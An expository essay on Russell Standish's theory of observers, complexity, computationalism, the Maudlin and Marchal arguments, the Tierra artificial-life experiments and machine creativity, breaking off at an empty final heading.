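# Russell Standish on computation, consciousness and whether machines can be minds

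## What does Standish mean by an observer and an observer moment?

Russell Standish is a theoretical physicist by training and an adjunct associate professor of mathematics at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. He has long worked on artificial life, the study of lifelike evolution inside computer programs. In *Theory of Nothing* (2006) he argues that the world we see is one of an infinite library of possible worlds, and that the library as a whole contains no information. The world an observer sees must be consistent with that observer's existence, so on his view fundamental physics and the science of the mind are closely connected.

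The book grew out of the Everything list, an email list that the computer engineer Wei Dai set up in 1998 for people who took seriously the idea that all possible universes exist. Standish also approached the subject from a more practical direction in his 2005 paper *The importance of the observer in science*, where he sets out to understand how evolution keeps producing new and more complex things, which no evolutionary algorithm had clearly managed to do. One difficulty was that researchers didn't agree on what complexity is. He blames the habit of leaving the observer out of scientific descriptions for the sake of objectivity, and he thinks complexity makes no sense without an observer.

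### The Plenitude

Several theories hold that every possible universe exists. The physicist Max Tegmark holds that every self-consistent mathematical structure physically exists, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber holds the same of every program that a universal computer could run to completion. Standish, in *Why Occam's Razor*, makes the simpler assumption that all infinitely long strings of 0s and 1s exist, with none more likely than any other and no computer needed to generate them. He calls the strings descriptions and the whole set the Plenitude or the Everything.

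Standish uses Claude Shannon's engineering sense of information, which measures how much a message rules out. Each bit you specify rules out half of the remaining strings. The Plenitude specifies no bits and rules out no strings, so its information content is exactly zero. A library of every possible book would be useless for the same reason, because to find the true ones you would already have to know what they contain. Standish concludes that the set of everything is on a par with nothing, which gives the book its title. Besides the existence of the strings, he must also assume that they carry equal weight, though it is hard to think of an assumption that commits him to less.

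His measure of complexity makes this precise:

C = L − log₂ ω

Here L is the length of the strings in bits, and ω (omega) is the number of strings of that length that mean the same thing to a given observer. There are 1,024 strings of 10 bits. If the first 3 bits fix the meaning and the observer ignores the other 7, then 2⁷ = 128 strings share that meaning. The logarithm of 128 to base 2 is 7, so C = 10 − 7 = 3 bits. If the observer reads one more bit, half of the 128 strings drop out, so ω falls to 64 and C rises to 4. For an observer who has read nothing, all 1,024 strings are equivalent and C = 0, which is a small-scale version of the Plenitude. With strings of 20 bits and the same 3 significant ones, ω is 2¹⁷ and C is still 3, so the formula extends to infinitely long strings as a limit.

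Because ω counts what an observer treats as equivalent, complexity depends on the observer. Standish gives the example of a random string. No program much shorter than the string itself will make a computer print it, so its complexity is high for the computer. A human sees a jumble of letters, much like any other. Nearly all strings are jumbles, so for the human the equivalence class is enormous and the complexity tiny. Standish doesn't regard this as a disaster for science, because most applications have an obvious way to sort things, and two people who sort them the same way will get the same complexity.

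Standish uses the same arithmetic to explain Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories. A meaning of complexity C covers a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of all strings, so a 3-bit meaning covers an eighth of them and a 4-bit meaning covers a sixteenth. He combines this with the self-sampling assumption, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers, and concludes that you should expect to live in one of the simplest worlds that could contain you.

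The philosopher John Leslie objected to all theories of this kind that disorderly worlds seem to outnumber orderly ones, so they need to explain why ours stays orderly. Standish replies with the example of a fire-breathing dragon, which air molecules could in principle come together to form. A description of that world would have to specify the states of some 10³⁰ molecules, whereas a description of ours needs only the big bang and the laws of physics, so the dragon's world has a minute share of the strings. This reply works only if observers ignore noise, since otherwise the random bits that follow the significant ones would show up as random events. Standish thinks observers evolved to ignore noise because an animal has to tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock quickly and on poor data.

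### Observers and their moments

For Standish, an observer is whatever gives data meaning. Formally, he treats it as a function that takes a string and returns a meaning, with the meanings numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. He also describes it more mechanically, as a machine that reads a string bit by bit and whose state after each bit is the meaning of what it has read so far. It must reach a meaning within a finite amount of subjective time, "or the observer simply ceases to be". If a computer could calculate the function, the observer would be equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Standish is more cautious about this possibility in the book.

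This definition requires very little. A thermostat meets it by sorting temperatures into two classes, and Standish himself uses a computer as the observer when he measures complexity. He uses the word in two senses. For the complexity formula, an observer can be anything that sorts data, but his reasoning about which world we should expect to see concerns conscious observers, who must meet further conditions, including self-awareness.

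An observer moment, a term from Bostrom, is an observer's state of knowledge at a given step. Standish treats it as equivalent to the set of all descriptions that fit what the observer knows. In the ten-bit example, an observer who has read 101 is at the observer moment consisting of the 128 strings that begin with 101. Nothing about the observer favours any one of these strings, so the observer is not in a particular string whose remaining bits are hidden. When the next bit comes, the set splits into 64 strings that begin with 1010 and 64 that begin with 1011. Each half is a new observer moment, and the Plenitude contains both.

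All the strings in the Plenitude simply exist, and nothing in it makes one come after another. Standish therefore adds an assumption, which he calls the TIME postulate, that every observer experiences observer moments one after another. He arrives at it by thinking about computation, where a machine needs time to keep its successive states apart, but he says he needs only the time and not the computer. Much depends on this postulate, including his derivation of quantum mechanics and his answer to Mallah, discussed below.

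### The view from inside and the view from outside

The earlier split from 128 strings to 64 and 64 can be described in two ways. From outside, in what Standish calls the third-person view, both halves exist and chance plays no part. In the first-person view, the observer reads a 0 or a 1 and could not have predicted which. Standish calls the link between the two views the projection postulate. For each possible experience there is an observer who has it, and because nothing distinguishes these observers beforehand, the outcome looks random to each of them. Physicists who accept the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics say much the same about measurement. They hold that the Multiverse, the whole collection of parallel worlds, is deterministic and that outcomes look random only to an observer inside a branch.

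Standish treats time similarly. He thinks the world has two equally valid descriptions. In the external one, time is a coordinate that clocks measure. The internal one has a past, a present and a future, and he calls this kind of time emergent. He thinks it is too strong to call the passage of time an illusion, as some philosophers and physicists do, because that implies we have tricked ourselves into seeing something that isn't there.

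Suppose you can describe a system in two languages, and the second contains a concept with no counterpart in the first. Standish calls that concept emergent relative to the first language. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. Watchers soon notice gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. The rules refer only to cells and their states, so an observer has to pick out the glider. The observer can then predict what the grid will do with much less work than simulating every cell, at least until two gliders collide. His other example is a gas. Newton's laws for its particles work equally well forwards and backwards in time, yet once we group together all the arrangements that have the same temperature and density, entropy goes up and almost never down. Standish points out that his fellow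 physicists would object strongly if anyone called that law an illusion. The comparison is good, but it shows only that an emergent concept can be useful and objective enough for science. Someone who thinks that only the particles exist could accept everything he says about gases.

The mind is also emergent, relative to the physics of the brain. But Standish thinks physics depends on the mind as well. He holds that the physical world is what observers read out of the Plenitude, and conjectures that all of physics may be reducible to properties of the observer. He accepts this circular dependence and calls his position idealist. To reconcile the two directions of dependence, he relies on the anthropic principle, which says that what an observer sees must be consistent with that observer's existence.

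For a realist the principle is a tautology, since the world has to allow for the people in it. Standish can't treat it as one, because if appearances come first, an observer might live in a virtual reality whose visible laws don't allow for a brain like the observer's. He grants that this is possible and says that the principle has held so far. The loop therefore depends on something closer to an empirical regularity than to a proof.

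A more basic objection is that a description is not the thing described. A string that describes a fire doesn't burn anyone. Standish replies that if we insist on a real thing behind the description, we must explain that thing too, and the explanation is never complete. He uses Immanuel Kant's distinction between the phenomenon, the thing as it appears, and the noumenon, the thing as it is. If we can explain all the phenomena without mentioning a noumenon, Standish suggests that "perhaps the noumenon can be dispatched", as Laplace is supposed to have dispatched God in conversation with Napoleon. He is right to say "perhaps". Completeness is a reason to prefer his theory if it works, but a realist can reply that there may be no complete explanation of the world.

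Whether Standish's approach works depends largely on how much physics he can derive from assumptions about observers, and his boldest claim is that quantum mechanics follows from the conditions of observation. He assumes the TIME postulate, the projection postulate, the anthropic principle, and the ordinary axioms of set theory and probability. He starts with the ensemble of possibilities open to an observer at a given time, which an observation reduces to the part that fits the outcome. He then adds such parts together, weighting each by the measure of observers who choose to make that observation. He argues that the weights should be complex numbers, because complex measures are the most general kind and we should expect to see the most general structure compatible with our existence. He uses the probabilities to define an inner product, a rule for combining two states into a number, and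 arrives at a Hilbert space, the mathematical setting that quantum mechanics textbooks simply postulate. Bruno Marchal, another member of the list, and the physicist Roy Frieden have reached quantum mechanics from other assumptions about observers, Marchal by taking the observer to be a computer program and Frieden from the statistics of measurement error. The step to complex numbers looks like the weak one in Standish's version, because the generality of a structure is a reason to allow for it but hardly shows that nature uses it. His result that probabilities are squared amplitudes is also less surprising than it seems, since he built the probabilities into the inner product.

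### The dispute with Jacques Mallah

On the Everything list, Standish and another member, Jacques Mallah, argued at length about how likely each successor to an observer moment is, assuming observer moments have successors. The argument arose over quantum immortality, the idea that in a many-worlds universe there is always some branch where you survive, so from your own point of view you never die.

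Mallah rejects the idea, and reasons as if your present moment were a random draw from a single distribution over all observer moments. If people were immortal, each life would contain a hundred years below the age of 100 and infinitely many above it, so a random draw would almost certainly land on a colossal age. You are not that old, which counts heavily against immortality. Mallah also argues that the idea is wrong about what dying is. If you survive an accident in only one branch out of a hundred, the total measure of your later moments shrinks to a hundredth, and Mallah counts that loss as dying.

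Standish applies the random draw only to the first moment of a life. The probability of each later moment is conditional on the moment before it. Under the TIME postulate, a person must be 40 before being 1,000, so an immortal has no reason to be surprised at being 40, and your age is not evidence about whether you will die. On the list, the two rules were called the absolute and the relative self-sampling assumption.

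Mallah's and Standish's rules give different results if, in the ten-bit example, an observer who has read 101 dies when the next bit is 0. Under Mallah's rule, 64 of the 128 strings that begin with 101 still contain the observer, so the surviving moment has half the measure of the one before. Under Standish's rule, there is no moment of being dead to experience, so the surviving moment is the only successor and follows with certainty.

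Neither argument seems likely to persuade the other side, because they disagree about the TIME postulate itself. If succession is part of being an observer, it makes sense to ask which moment comes next, and a conditional probability is the natural answer. But perhaps my moments are connected only because some of them contain memories of others. Then nobody travels along the series, and there is no good reason to treat its first member differently from the rest. Standish can rightly point out that physicists always ask for the probability of a result given the present state, but this doesn't settle much, because ordinary experiments leave the experimenter alive and the two rules then agree about the result. His rule also protects quantum immortality from the most obvious everyday evidence against it, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of the rule. Although he does not put it this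 way, his explanation of Occam's razor seems to imply that he could not drop the overall draw altogether, since it relies on that draw to determine which kind of world an observer starts in.

Like Standish, the physicist Markus Müller prefers conditional questions. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), he starts from the present state of a "self" and asks what that self should expect to experience next. He concludes that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, a brain formed by random fluctuations, however many the universe contains. Unlike Standish, he denies that his theory is really a form of idealism, and he does not tie it directly to consciousness.

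## Does Standish think that minds are computations?

In *Theory of Nothing*, Standish gives more than one answer to whether a Turing machine could do everything that a human observer does. He is more consistent about functionalism, a weaker view that he assumes without arguing for it.

### Functionalism and the doctor's offer

Standish shares the functionalist view that anything that works in the same way as a brain has the same mind. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, notes that functionalism was the most popular account of consciousness in a 2020 survey of philosophers. But "in the same way" is vague. The philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, points out that sending nerve impulses is part of how a brain works. A functionalist who counts every such detail is saying little more than that physically identical brains have identical minds.

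Computationalism removes the vagueness by choosing a level of detail, the machine table. This table specifies what a Turing machine writes, where it moves and which state it enters next, for each combination of current state and symbol read. On this view, a machine with the right table could reproduce your mind exactly, whether it was made of silicon or water pipes.

In *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, Standish (2016) retells Bruno Marchal's test for whether you believe that minds are computations. In it, you have terminal brain cancer, and your doctor offers to replace your brain with a computer running a program that starts from the strengths of your synapses. If you don't think you would survive that, the doctor offers a computer that simulates every atom in your brain, and failing that, one that simulates the elementary particles quantum mechanically. If you say "yes" to any of these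 offers, you are a computationalist.

The doctor offers only computers. A functionalist could refuse them all and still accept a mechanical brain with a part that no Turing machine can imitate, such as a source of genuine randomness. Standish thinks that creative thought needs such a source.

### Weak AI and strong AI

Standish uses "weak AI" for the claim that conscious machines are possible, and "strong AI" for the claim that a computer can simulate any conscious being. This is confusing, because most philosophers use the terms as John Searle did in 1980. For Searle, strong AI is the claim that a computer has a mind simply because it runs the right program. Weak AI is the claim that computers are useful tools for studying minds, which even someone certain that no machine will ever be conscious can accept.

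Standish's strong AI also goes further than the claim Searle attacked, which is that the right kind of computational structure is enough for a mind. David Chalmers calls that claim computational sufficiency in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. Someone could accept it and still think that some minds depend on something else as well. Standish's strong AI covers every conscious being, so it rules that out.

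Weak AI in his sense, by contrast, is true if even one machine is conscious. If human minds depend on something a Turing machine lacks, strong AI is false. But a simpler mind might still run on an ordinary computer, or a computer with a random device attached might have a mind like ours. So Standish can consistently reject strong AI and accept weak AI.

### Marchal's duplication case

In chapter 1 of the book, Standish calls computationalism "strictly false, although probably a useful approximation". In chapter 4 he says only that he has "sometimes" considered himself a non-computationalist, and adds that Marchal's version of computationalism allows for the randomness that Standish requires.

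An exchange on the Everything list helps to explain the change of tone. In February 2006, under the heading *Re: Artificial Philosophizing*, Standish told Marchal that his own computer could do more than a Turing machine, because a person typing on the keyboard feeds it genuine randomness. He argued that a Turing machine can generate all the random strings but can't pick out one of them as a Geiger counter does. Marchal answered that it can, in effect, if it copies you each time it generates a bit. Standish agreed this was right if you assume computationalism, but he doubted that a Geiger counter works that way.

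In Marchal's best-known illustration, a machine in Brussels scans a traveller's body, destroys it, and sends the data to Washington and Moscow, where two other machines each build a copy. Anyone who says yes to the doctor should expect to survive this. If the data had gone only to Washington, the traveller would have woken up there, and it is hard to see how an extra copy in Moscow could prevent that. The same reasoning applies to Moscow.

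Before leaving, the traveller writes down in a diary which city will be visible when the door opens. If the entry is "Washington" or "Moscow", the copy in the other city finds that it is wrong. "Both" is wrong for each copy, since each sees only one city. No choice of city is right for both copies, even though the machines are deterministic and the traveller may know exactly how they work.

If every copy returns to Brussels and repeats the trip, ten rounds produce 1,024 diaries, one for each string of 10 bits. Of these, 252 record five visits to each city, and only two record the same city every time. Most of the diarists would say that a coin toss had decided each destination.

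This is the same contrast between the outside and inside views as in Standish's projection postulate. One can object that the traveller isn't ignorant of anything. Standish himself writes that even an omniscient god could not know what you will experience next, because the question of which future "you" is the real one is ill-posed. If the question has no answer, "uncertainty" seems the wrong word. He could reply that, under the TIME postulate, every observer moment has a successor, so the traveller can expect a next experience even though nothing settles which one it will be. Someone who rejects the postulate could accept all the facts about the copies and deny that chance is involved.

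The duplication case partly reconciles Standish's statements. Seen from outside, a Turing machine running by itself never produces a random bit, and Standish thinks computationalism is false if it means that a mind is only such a machine. In Marchal's version the program is just as deterministic, but it has many copies with different futures, and each copy encounters events it could not have predicted.

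Part of the remaining question is what the word "computation" covers. The blog post *Randomness and Computation* reports that the computer scientists Michael Rabin and Martin Davis both declined to call a random process a computation, Rabin because you can't repeat it, while the philosopher Jack Copeland disagreed. But Marchal starts from the claim that a Turing machine can reproduce a mind exactly, and he does not weaken it. If Standish thinks that Marchal's version supplies all the randomness a mind needs, he no longer has his reason for saying "strictly false". The word "sometimes" suggests that Standish had not made up his mind.

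### From copies to all possible programs

Standish and Kim Jones translated Marchal's book *The Amoeba's Secret* (2023) into English. Marchal uses the duplication case as a step towards the much more radical conclusion that the physical world is not fundamental.

He imagines a program called the universal dovetailer, which runs every possible program on every possible input. Some programs never end, so it alternates between them, running one step at a time and adding new programs as it goes. If computationalism is true, every possible experience occurs somewhere in this run. Infinitely many of the programs share your history up to now and differ later, so you are always in the traveller's position.

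To get odds out of this, Standish defines a measure on sets of programs that perform the same computation for their first k steps. For a set α, it is

μ(α) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) u(p, α)

The sum is over all programs p, where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and u(p, α) is 1 if p eventually runs a member of α and 0 if it doesn't. Each extra bit halves the weight, as with the strings in Standish's account of Occam's razor. The total over all observer moments is probably infinite, in which case there is no overall distribution from which to draw a moment at random, as Mallah wanted to do. But the ratio between the measure of a moment and that of its successor is well defined, which suits Standish's preference for conditional probabilities. These ratios are not yet probabilities, because a program that runs two of the possible successors counts towards both, so the ratios can add up to more than 1.

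Any universal computer can run the dovetailer, including one made of pebbles that a child moves according to the rules of the Game of Life. You could not tell from your experience which computer was running it. Standish calls this a "Turing curtain" between us and whatever is ultimately real. Marchal concludes that physics must follow from the mathematics of computation, with no contribution from the hardware.

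The argument has a loophole, because the universe might be too small, or end too soon, to run enough of the dovetailer. Conscious programs would then exist only where matter ran them, and the nature of matter would affect what anyone experienced. Marchal calls a universe with enough resources "robust", and he developed his movie graph argument to show that matter explains nothing even in a universe that isn't robust.

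### Olympia and Klara

Maudlin published a closely related argument in 1989. Marchal had found his own version independently the year before, according to *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, a post on the Everything list. Maudlin argues that a computational theory of consciousness is impossible because it conflicts with a modest assumption about matter, which he calls the supervenience thesis. The thesis is that two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same conscious experience, if any, over that period. It implies that placing an inert object next to a system can't create or destroy a toothache.

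According to the computational theory, every conscious state has a program that produces it in any machine that runs the program on the right input, and nothing is conscious unless it performs a nontrivial computation. Maudlin does not rely on the feeling that beer cans and windmills can't think, because he finds it no easier to see how neurons could.

He also rejects Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a man who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by shuffling cards according to rules. Maudlin says that if the man were running a program for toothache, nobody would expect his own tooth to hurt, because the pain would belong to a different mind.

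His own argument compares two machines, named after characters in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. Klara runs a program on a fixed input and produces an experience, such as a toothache. Someone records its state at every step. Olympia then follows the recording, going through the same states in the same order. This task is trivial, so according to the computational theory Olympia feels nothing.

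A computationalist will object that Olympia only appears to be doing what Klara does. If one program combines two registers with "or" and another uses "and", they give the same result when both registers hold "true", but they would have given different results if one register had held "false". Which computation a machine performs therefore depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances. Klara would have responded to a different value in a register, whereas Olympia would have carried on with the recording.

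Maudlin therefore attaches a spare Klara to every step of the recording, already set to that point in the calculation. If Olympia's state departs from the recording, the spare takes over and finishes the calculation correctly. Olympia would now give the right result whatever happened, so the computationalist has to say that the toothache is back. But the state never departs from the recording, so the spares never move. Disconnecting them leaves the physical activity exactly the same, yet the computationalist has to say that the toothache disappears. Connecting or disconnecting unused machinery would then switch a mind on or off, which the supervenience thesis forbids.

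In Marchal's version, a camera films artificial neurons in a glass plate as they signal to one another with light during a conscious episode. Marchal then cuts the connections between the neurons and projects the film onto the plate, so that each neuron still lights up at the right moment. The plate and the lamp now contribute nothing, so he removes the plate and switches off the lamp, leaving a strip of film running through a projector. Because motion is relative, someone running past a stationary film would do just as well. If consciousness depended only on the sequence of physical states, the film would be conscious whenever someone ran past it.

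### Where Maudlin, Marchal and Standish end up

Maudlin keeps the supervenience thesis and gives up the computational theory, while Marchal does the reverse and denies that consciousness supervenes on matter. Marchal (2009) wrote on the list that these arguments show that consciousness is not related to any physical activity at all. On this view, minds depend on computations as mathematical objects, and no physical computer has to run them.

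Standish tries to keep both. In *Theory of Nothing* he proposes that the alternatives Maudlin treats as mere possibilities happen in other branches of the Multiverse, and he takes the puzzle as a reason to believe in many worlds.

Standish does not follow Marchal because one of the assumptions of his physics, the anthropic principle, requires mind to depend in some way on matter. In the February 2006 message, he calls the mutual dependence of mind and matter a "strange loop", Douglas Hofstadter's phrase, and says he holds to it because he has never managed to derive the anthropic principle from anything simpler. He later describes the principle as a form of physical supervenience, since it requires the world we see to contain a body that can support us.

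The argument for many worlds works by elimination, so it depends on ruling out other responses to Maudlin's argument, and philosophers have proposed several. Eric Barnes, in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), argues that Olympia does not compute at all, because her input does not actively cause what she does. Valerie Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, says that Maudlin misconceives the difference between an algorithm and the actual computation. Colin Klein, in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), grants that Olympia computes but classes her with Turing's O-machines, which can look up answers from an outside source called an oracle. On Klein's view, adding the spare Klaras doesn't change that, so we can learn little about ordinary Turing machines from Olympia.

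If Klein is right, a computationalist can say that Olympia feels nothing whether or not the spares are connected. The puzzle then does not support many worlds. Standish calls Klein's objection interesting but does not answer it.

### Why should other branches matter?

Standish's proposal removes the contradiction. No physical machine is perfectly reliable, so in some branches noise flips one of Olympia's registers. If the spares are connected, one of them then takes over. If they aren't, Olympia keeps following the recording. The two arrangements look identical in our branch but differ physically across the Multiverse, so a mental difference between them no longer breaks the rule that every mental difference needs a physical one.

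But this doesn't explain why that physical difference should matter to a toothache in this branch. Maudlin ignored the spares because they have no causal contact with the activity that produces the pain, and a spare that starts up in another branch has no more contact with it than one that stays idle in this one. The proposal also suggests that the quality of Olympia's components could affect the pain, which is hard to believe. Better components would make errors rarer, so the spares would be at work in a smaller share of the branches.

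Standish's best reply is probably one he doesn't spell out. He defines an observer moment as the set of all descriptions that fit what the observer knows, so an observer is never confined to a single branch. It would then be natural for a mind to depend on what happens in many branches at once. This reply works for branches that the observer can't yet tell apart, but less well for a branch in which a register flipped a minute ago and changed what the observer felt, because that branch belongs to a different observer moment.

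Standish also offers a reply to Maudlin that doesn't require other branches to exist. He suggests that perhaps a program can be conscious only while it receives input from a non-computational environment. A closed program of the kind Maudlin describes would then feel nothing, so there would be no toothache to switch off. Dreams are not a counterexample, because a dreaming brain processes its own synaptic noise.

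This is close to the position of chapter 1, except that the randomness is outside the program. It is hard to reconcile with the same paper's statement that running a program again with the same input produces the same experience. If you record the random input and play it back, Standish would have to say both that the experience recurs, because the input is the same, and that it doesn't, because the source is no longer random.

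He might deny that a replay is a new experience. By his account, Marchal similarly says that the experience belongs to the original computation, and that showing the film doesn't attach it to another time and place. Maudlin would object that experiences happen at particular times, and that surgeons can cause a pain at a given moment by stimulating the brain then.

The puzzle also seems to return on a larger scale. The Multiverse as a whole is deterministic, so we can suppose that a computer in a universe with only one branch could simulate all of it. Every alternative that Standish relies on would then occur inside the simulation. We could record the run, build an enormous Olympia to replay it, and attach a spare computer at each step in case a register holds the wrong value. No register ever would, so the spares would stay idle, and Maudlin could again ask what difference they make.

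Some of what Standish says about the dovetailer would apply to this machine. In a classroom, Alice's experience depends on the state of the room, because her brain is in it. But nothing in the room has to change when you shift your attention from Alice's experience to Bob's. Similarly, no particular experience depends on the state of the dovetailer as a whole, since it contains all of them. So it may be a mistake to ask whether the enormous Olympia is conscious. One can still ask whether anyone in the replay is conscious, and the classroom comparison does not help answer that.

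Standish accepts that appealing to many worlds does not answer Marchal's argument. A multiverse in which all possible human experiences occur counts as robust, even if it is finite, and in a robust universe Marchal's earlier argument applies without films or recordings. Standish concludes that if we accept computationalism in such a universe, the physics we observe follows from the properties of universal computation, and ultimately from arithmetic, and the underlying hardware explains nothing about it. If there is only one world, he thinks we have to give up computationalism. He does not say in the paper whether he is a computationalist.

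## How can there be creativity and free will in a deterministic multiverse?

Standish doubts that a Turing machine could reproduce a mind, mainly because he thinks creative thought needs genuine randomness. In chapter 6 of *Theory of Nothing* he argues that creativity is an evolutionary process. Species change because offspring vary and some variants do better than others, and he thinks new ideas arise in much the same way. Both processes need a source of variation. Mutations provide it in organisms, and he suggests that brains may get it by amplifying noise at the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. A synapse sometimes fails to pass on an impulse, and when two thoughts are almost equally likely to come to mind, a few such failures could decide between them.

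The Multiverse as a whole is deterministic, so nothing in it could have gone differently. In *Evolution in the Multiverse*, Standish therefore treats variation as a branching of histories. An animal's offspring has one form in some branches and another in others. Schrödinger's equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, determines the measure of each variant, roughly its share of the branches, and natural selection makes some shares grow and others shrink. Since every variant exists in some branch, evolution seems to invent nothing across all the branches together, and novelty exists only for an observer inside a branch.

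### Why a known program runs out of surprises

Standish writes in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* that "algorithms can never create information, only destroy it." Suppose a program 1,000 bits long prints a million digits. Anyone who has the program can print the digits again, so they contain at most about 1,000 bits of information. Running the program longer produces more digits but hardly any more information. If a mind were a program of this kind, its creativity would be limited in the same way.

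Standish makes an exception for programs that an observer cannot reverse-engineer. Cryptographers design random number generators so that nobody can feasibly work out the starting value, or seed, from the output. To someone without the seed, each new bit rules out half of the remaining possibilities, just as a coin toss would. Because Standish defines complexity relative to an observer, the output is complex for that person but simple for whoever chose the seed. This large exception allows a deterministic machine to be creative to any observer who can't reverse-engineer it.

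Standish also infers that if a simulated world has limited complexity, so do the organisms in it. This inference needs care because a part can be more complex than the whole. The Plenitude, for example, contains no information at all, yet its members include strings of every complexity. Singling out a part takes extra information to specify where it is. In a simulation that runs for 10¹⁰ steps in a memory of 131,072 locations, that takes about 33 bits for the time and 17 for the place, plus a few for the organism's length. An organism could therefore be more complex than the whole simulation, but only slightly, and the possible excess grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

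### The Tierra experiment

Standish used Tierra, an artificial-life system that Tom Ray described in 1991, to test the need for randomness. In Tierra, short programs copy themselves inside a computer's memory, compete for space and processor time, and change through copying errors. The timing of these errors is set by a pseudorandom number generator, a short algorithm whose output passes statistical tests for randomness. Standish replaced it with HAVEGE, which draws randomness from unpredictable physical events inside a working computer.

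He also varied how heavily the system penalises long organisms. An organism of length ℓ gets processor time in proportion to ℓˢ. When s is 0, all organisms get equal time, so the short ones copy themselves faster and outcompete the longer ones. When s is 1, extra length is no disadvantage, and organisms fill up with junk until one takes up more than half of the memory and can no longer reproduce. Standish ran both generators at values of s from 0.90 to 1.00, for ten billion instructions unless the population died out first.

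Complexity peaked when s was about 0.95 or 0.96. The most complex organism, nearly twice as complex as the ancestor, appeared in a HAVEGE run, but Standish thought the difference between the generators was unlikely to be statistically significant. In April 2005 he told the Everything list that he had added ISAAC, a cryptographic generator. The built-in generator's results were now distinctly different from those of HAVEGE and ISAAC, which hardly differed from each other. By the time of the book, he found no real difference among the three.

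The 2005 and 2006 results both count against the claim that evolution needs true randomness. ISAAC is an algorithm, so if it does as well as HAVEGE, evolution needs only variation that the evolving organisms can't predict. Standish had written on the list that algorithmic randomness seemed "good enough to fool learning algorithms". Pete Carlton, another member, replied that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had predicted something similar.

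But the experiment was too weak to settle the matter. Complexity did not keep growing with either of the first two generators, so the runs could hardly show what kind of randomness sustained growth requires. The organisms also stayed far below the theoretical ceiling. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, so each one carries 5 bits. The ancestor is 80 instructions long, so its complexity is at most 400 bits, and the best organism had less than 800. The program behind each run includes the Tierra software, which is vastly longer than that, so a pseudorandom generator could have run for a very long time before the ceiling limited complexity.

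Standish contrasts Tierra with life on Earth, which can draw on quantum randomness and did become complex. His own anthropic reasoning weakens the comparison, though he doesn't make the connection. In *Evolution in the Multiverse* he argues that we were bound to find complex life in our past, because otherwise we wouldn't be here to look, but that this doesn't guarantee complexity in artificial life. If so, the complexity of life on Earth is only weak evidence that Tierra failed to become complex for lack of quantum randomness.

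### Machines that make discoveries

Standish wrote in 2006 that no creative machine yet existed, but now some do, and one of the best examples works the way he said creativity works. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a population of candidate programs. A language model proposes changes to them, a scoring function tests the results, and the next round starts from the best candidates. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known construction in about 75% of them and found a better one in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, fewer than the method mathematicians had derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work required. *Mathematical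 exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) extends the approach to 67 problems and reports improvements on some of the best known results.

People still contribute judgement by choosing the problem and writing the scoring function, but that doesn't necessarily make them the inventors of what the machine produces, just as a pigeon breeder doesn't invent feathers by choosing which birds to keep.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. Some of the creativity was human. *AI-assisted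 proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and steered the work to one in which two ideas could be combined. By Alpöge's account, Claude then found a decisive step near the end. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between this proof and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence that a machine can be creative, because a single prompt leaves little room for steering.

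The successes also show that Standish's ceiling has little to do with mathematical creativity. A short program could list every valid Lean proof in order of length, and it would eventually print a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. So in the sense relevant to the ceiling, the proof contains very little information beyond the statement of the theorem. The hard part is finding it in a practical amount of time. Standish could reply that the proof is complex for mathematicians, who can't run through the list, but that reply relies on his exception for programs nobody can understand.

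He could also point out that language models aren't closed programs, since they have absorbed enormous amounts of human writing and the computers that run them can pick up a little physical randomness. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such systems create everything from nothing, but it doesn't show that they need a physical source of randomness, such as a Geiger counter, to be creative. Language models commonly choose their words using pseudorandom numbers, and it is hard to believe that a discovery would lose its originality because someone had recorded the seed.

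None of this shows whether the machines are conscious. Standish's model of a creative process is biological evolution, which produced eyes and wings and, as far as anyone knows, is not conscious.

### The ability to do something irrational

In section 9.4 of the book, Standish defines free will as the ability of a conscious entity to do something irrational. A perfectly rational agent with fixed aims and information can do only one thing, unless several options are equally good, so anyone who knows its aims and information can predict what it will do. On this view, being free means being able to depart from that predictable course. Someone who always acts sensibly can still be free, because the definition requires only the ability to act irrationally.

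Standish can accept that the Multiverse is deterministic and still say that your choices are open. Suppose you are choosing between tea and coffee, and amplified synaptic noise leads to tea in 70% of the branches and coffee in 30%. Schrödinger's equation fixes those proportions, but from inside a branch, no fact about you beforehand determines which drink you end up with.

Standish denies free will to Klara, the machine that runs a fixed program on a fixed input in Maudlin's argument. He also denies it to a giant lookup table, which might converse as well as a person because it contains a prepared reply to everything anyone might say to it. Such a table is possible only in principle, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ different messages of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

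Neither machine can do anything except what its program or its table entries dictate. Whoever filled in the table could have included some very silly replies, but the machine would still have no alternative to giving them. The word "irrational" in the definition therefore has to cover both acting against reason and acting in a way that wasn't fixed beforehand.

### An arms race of prediction

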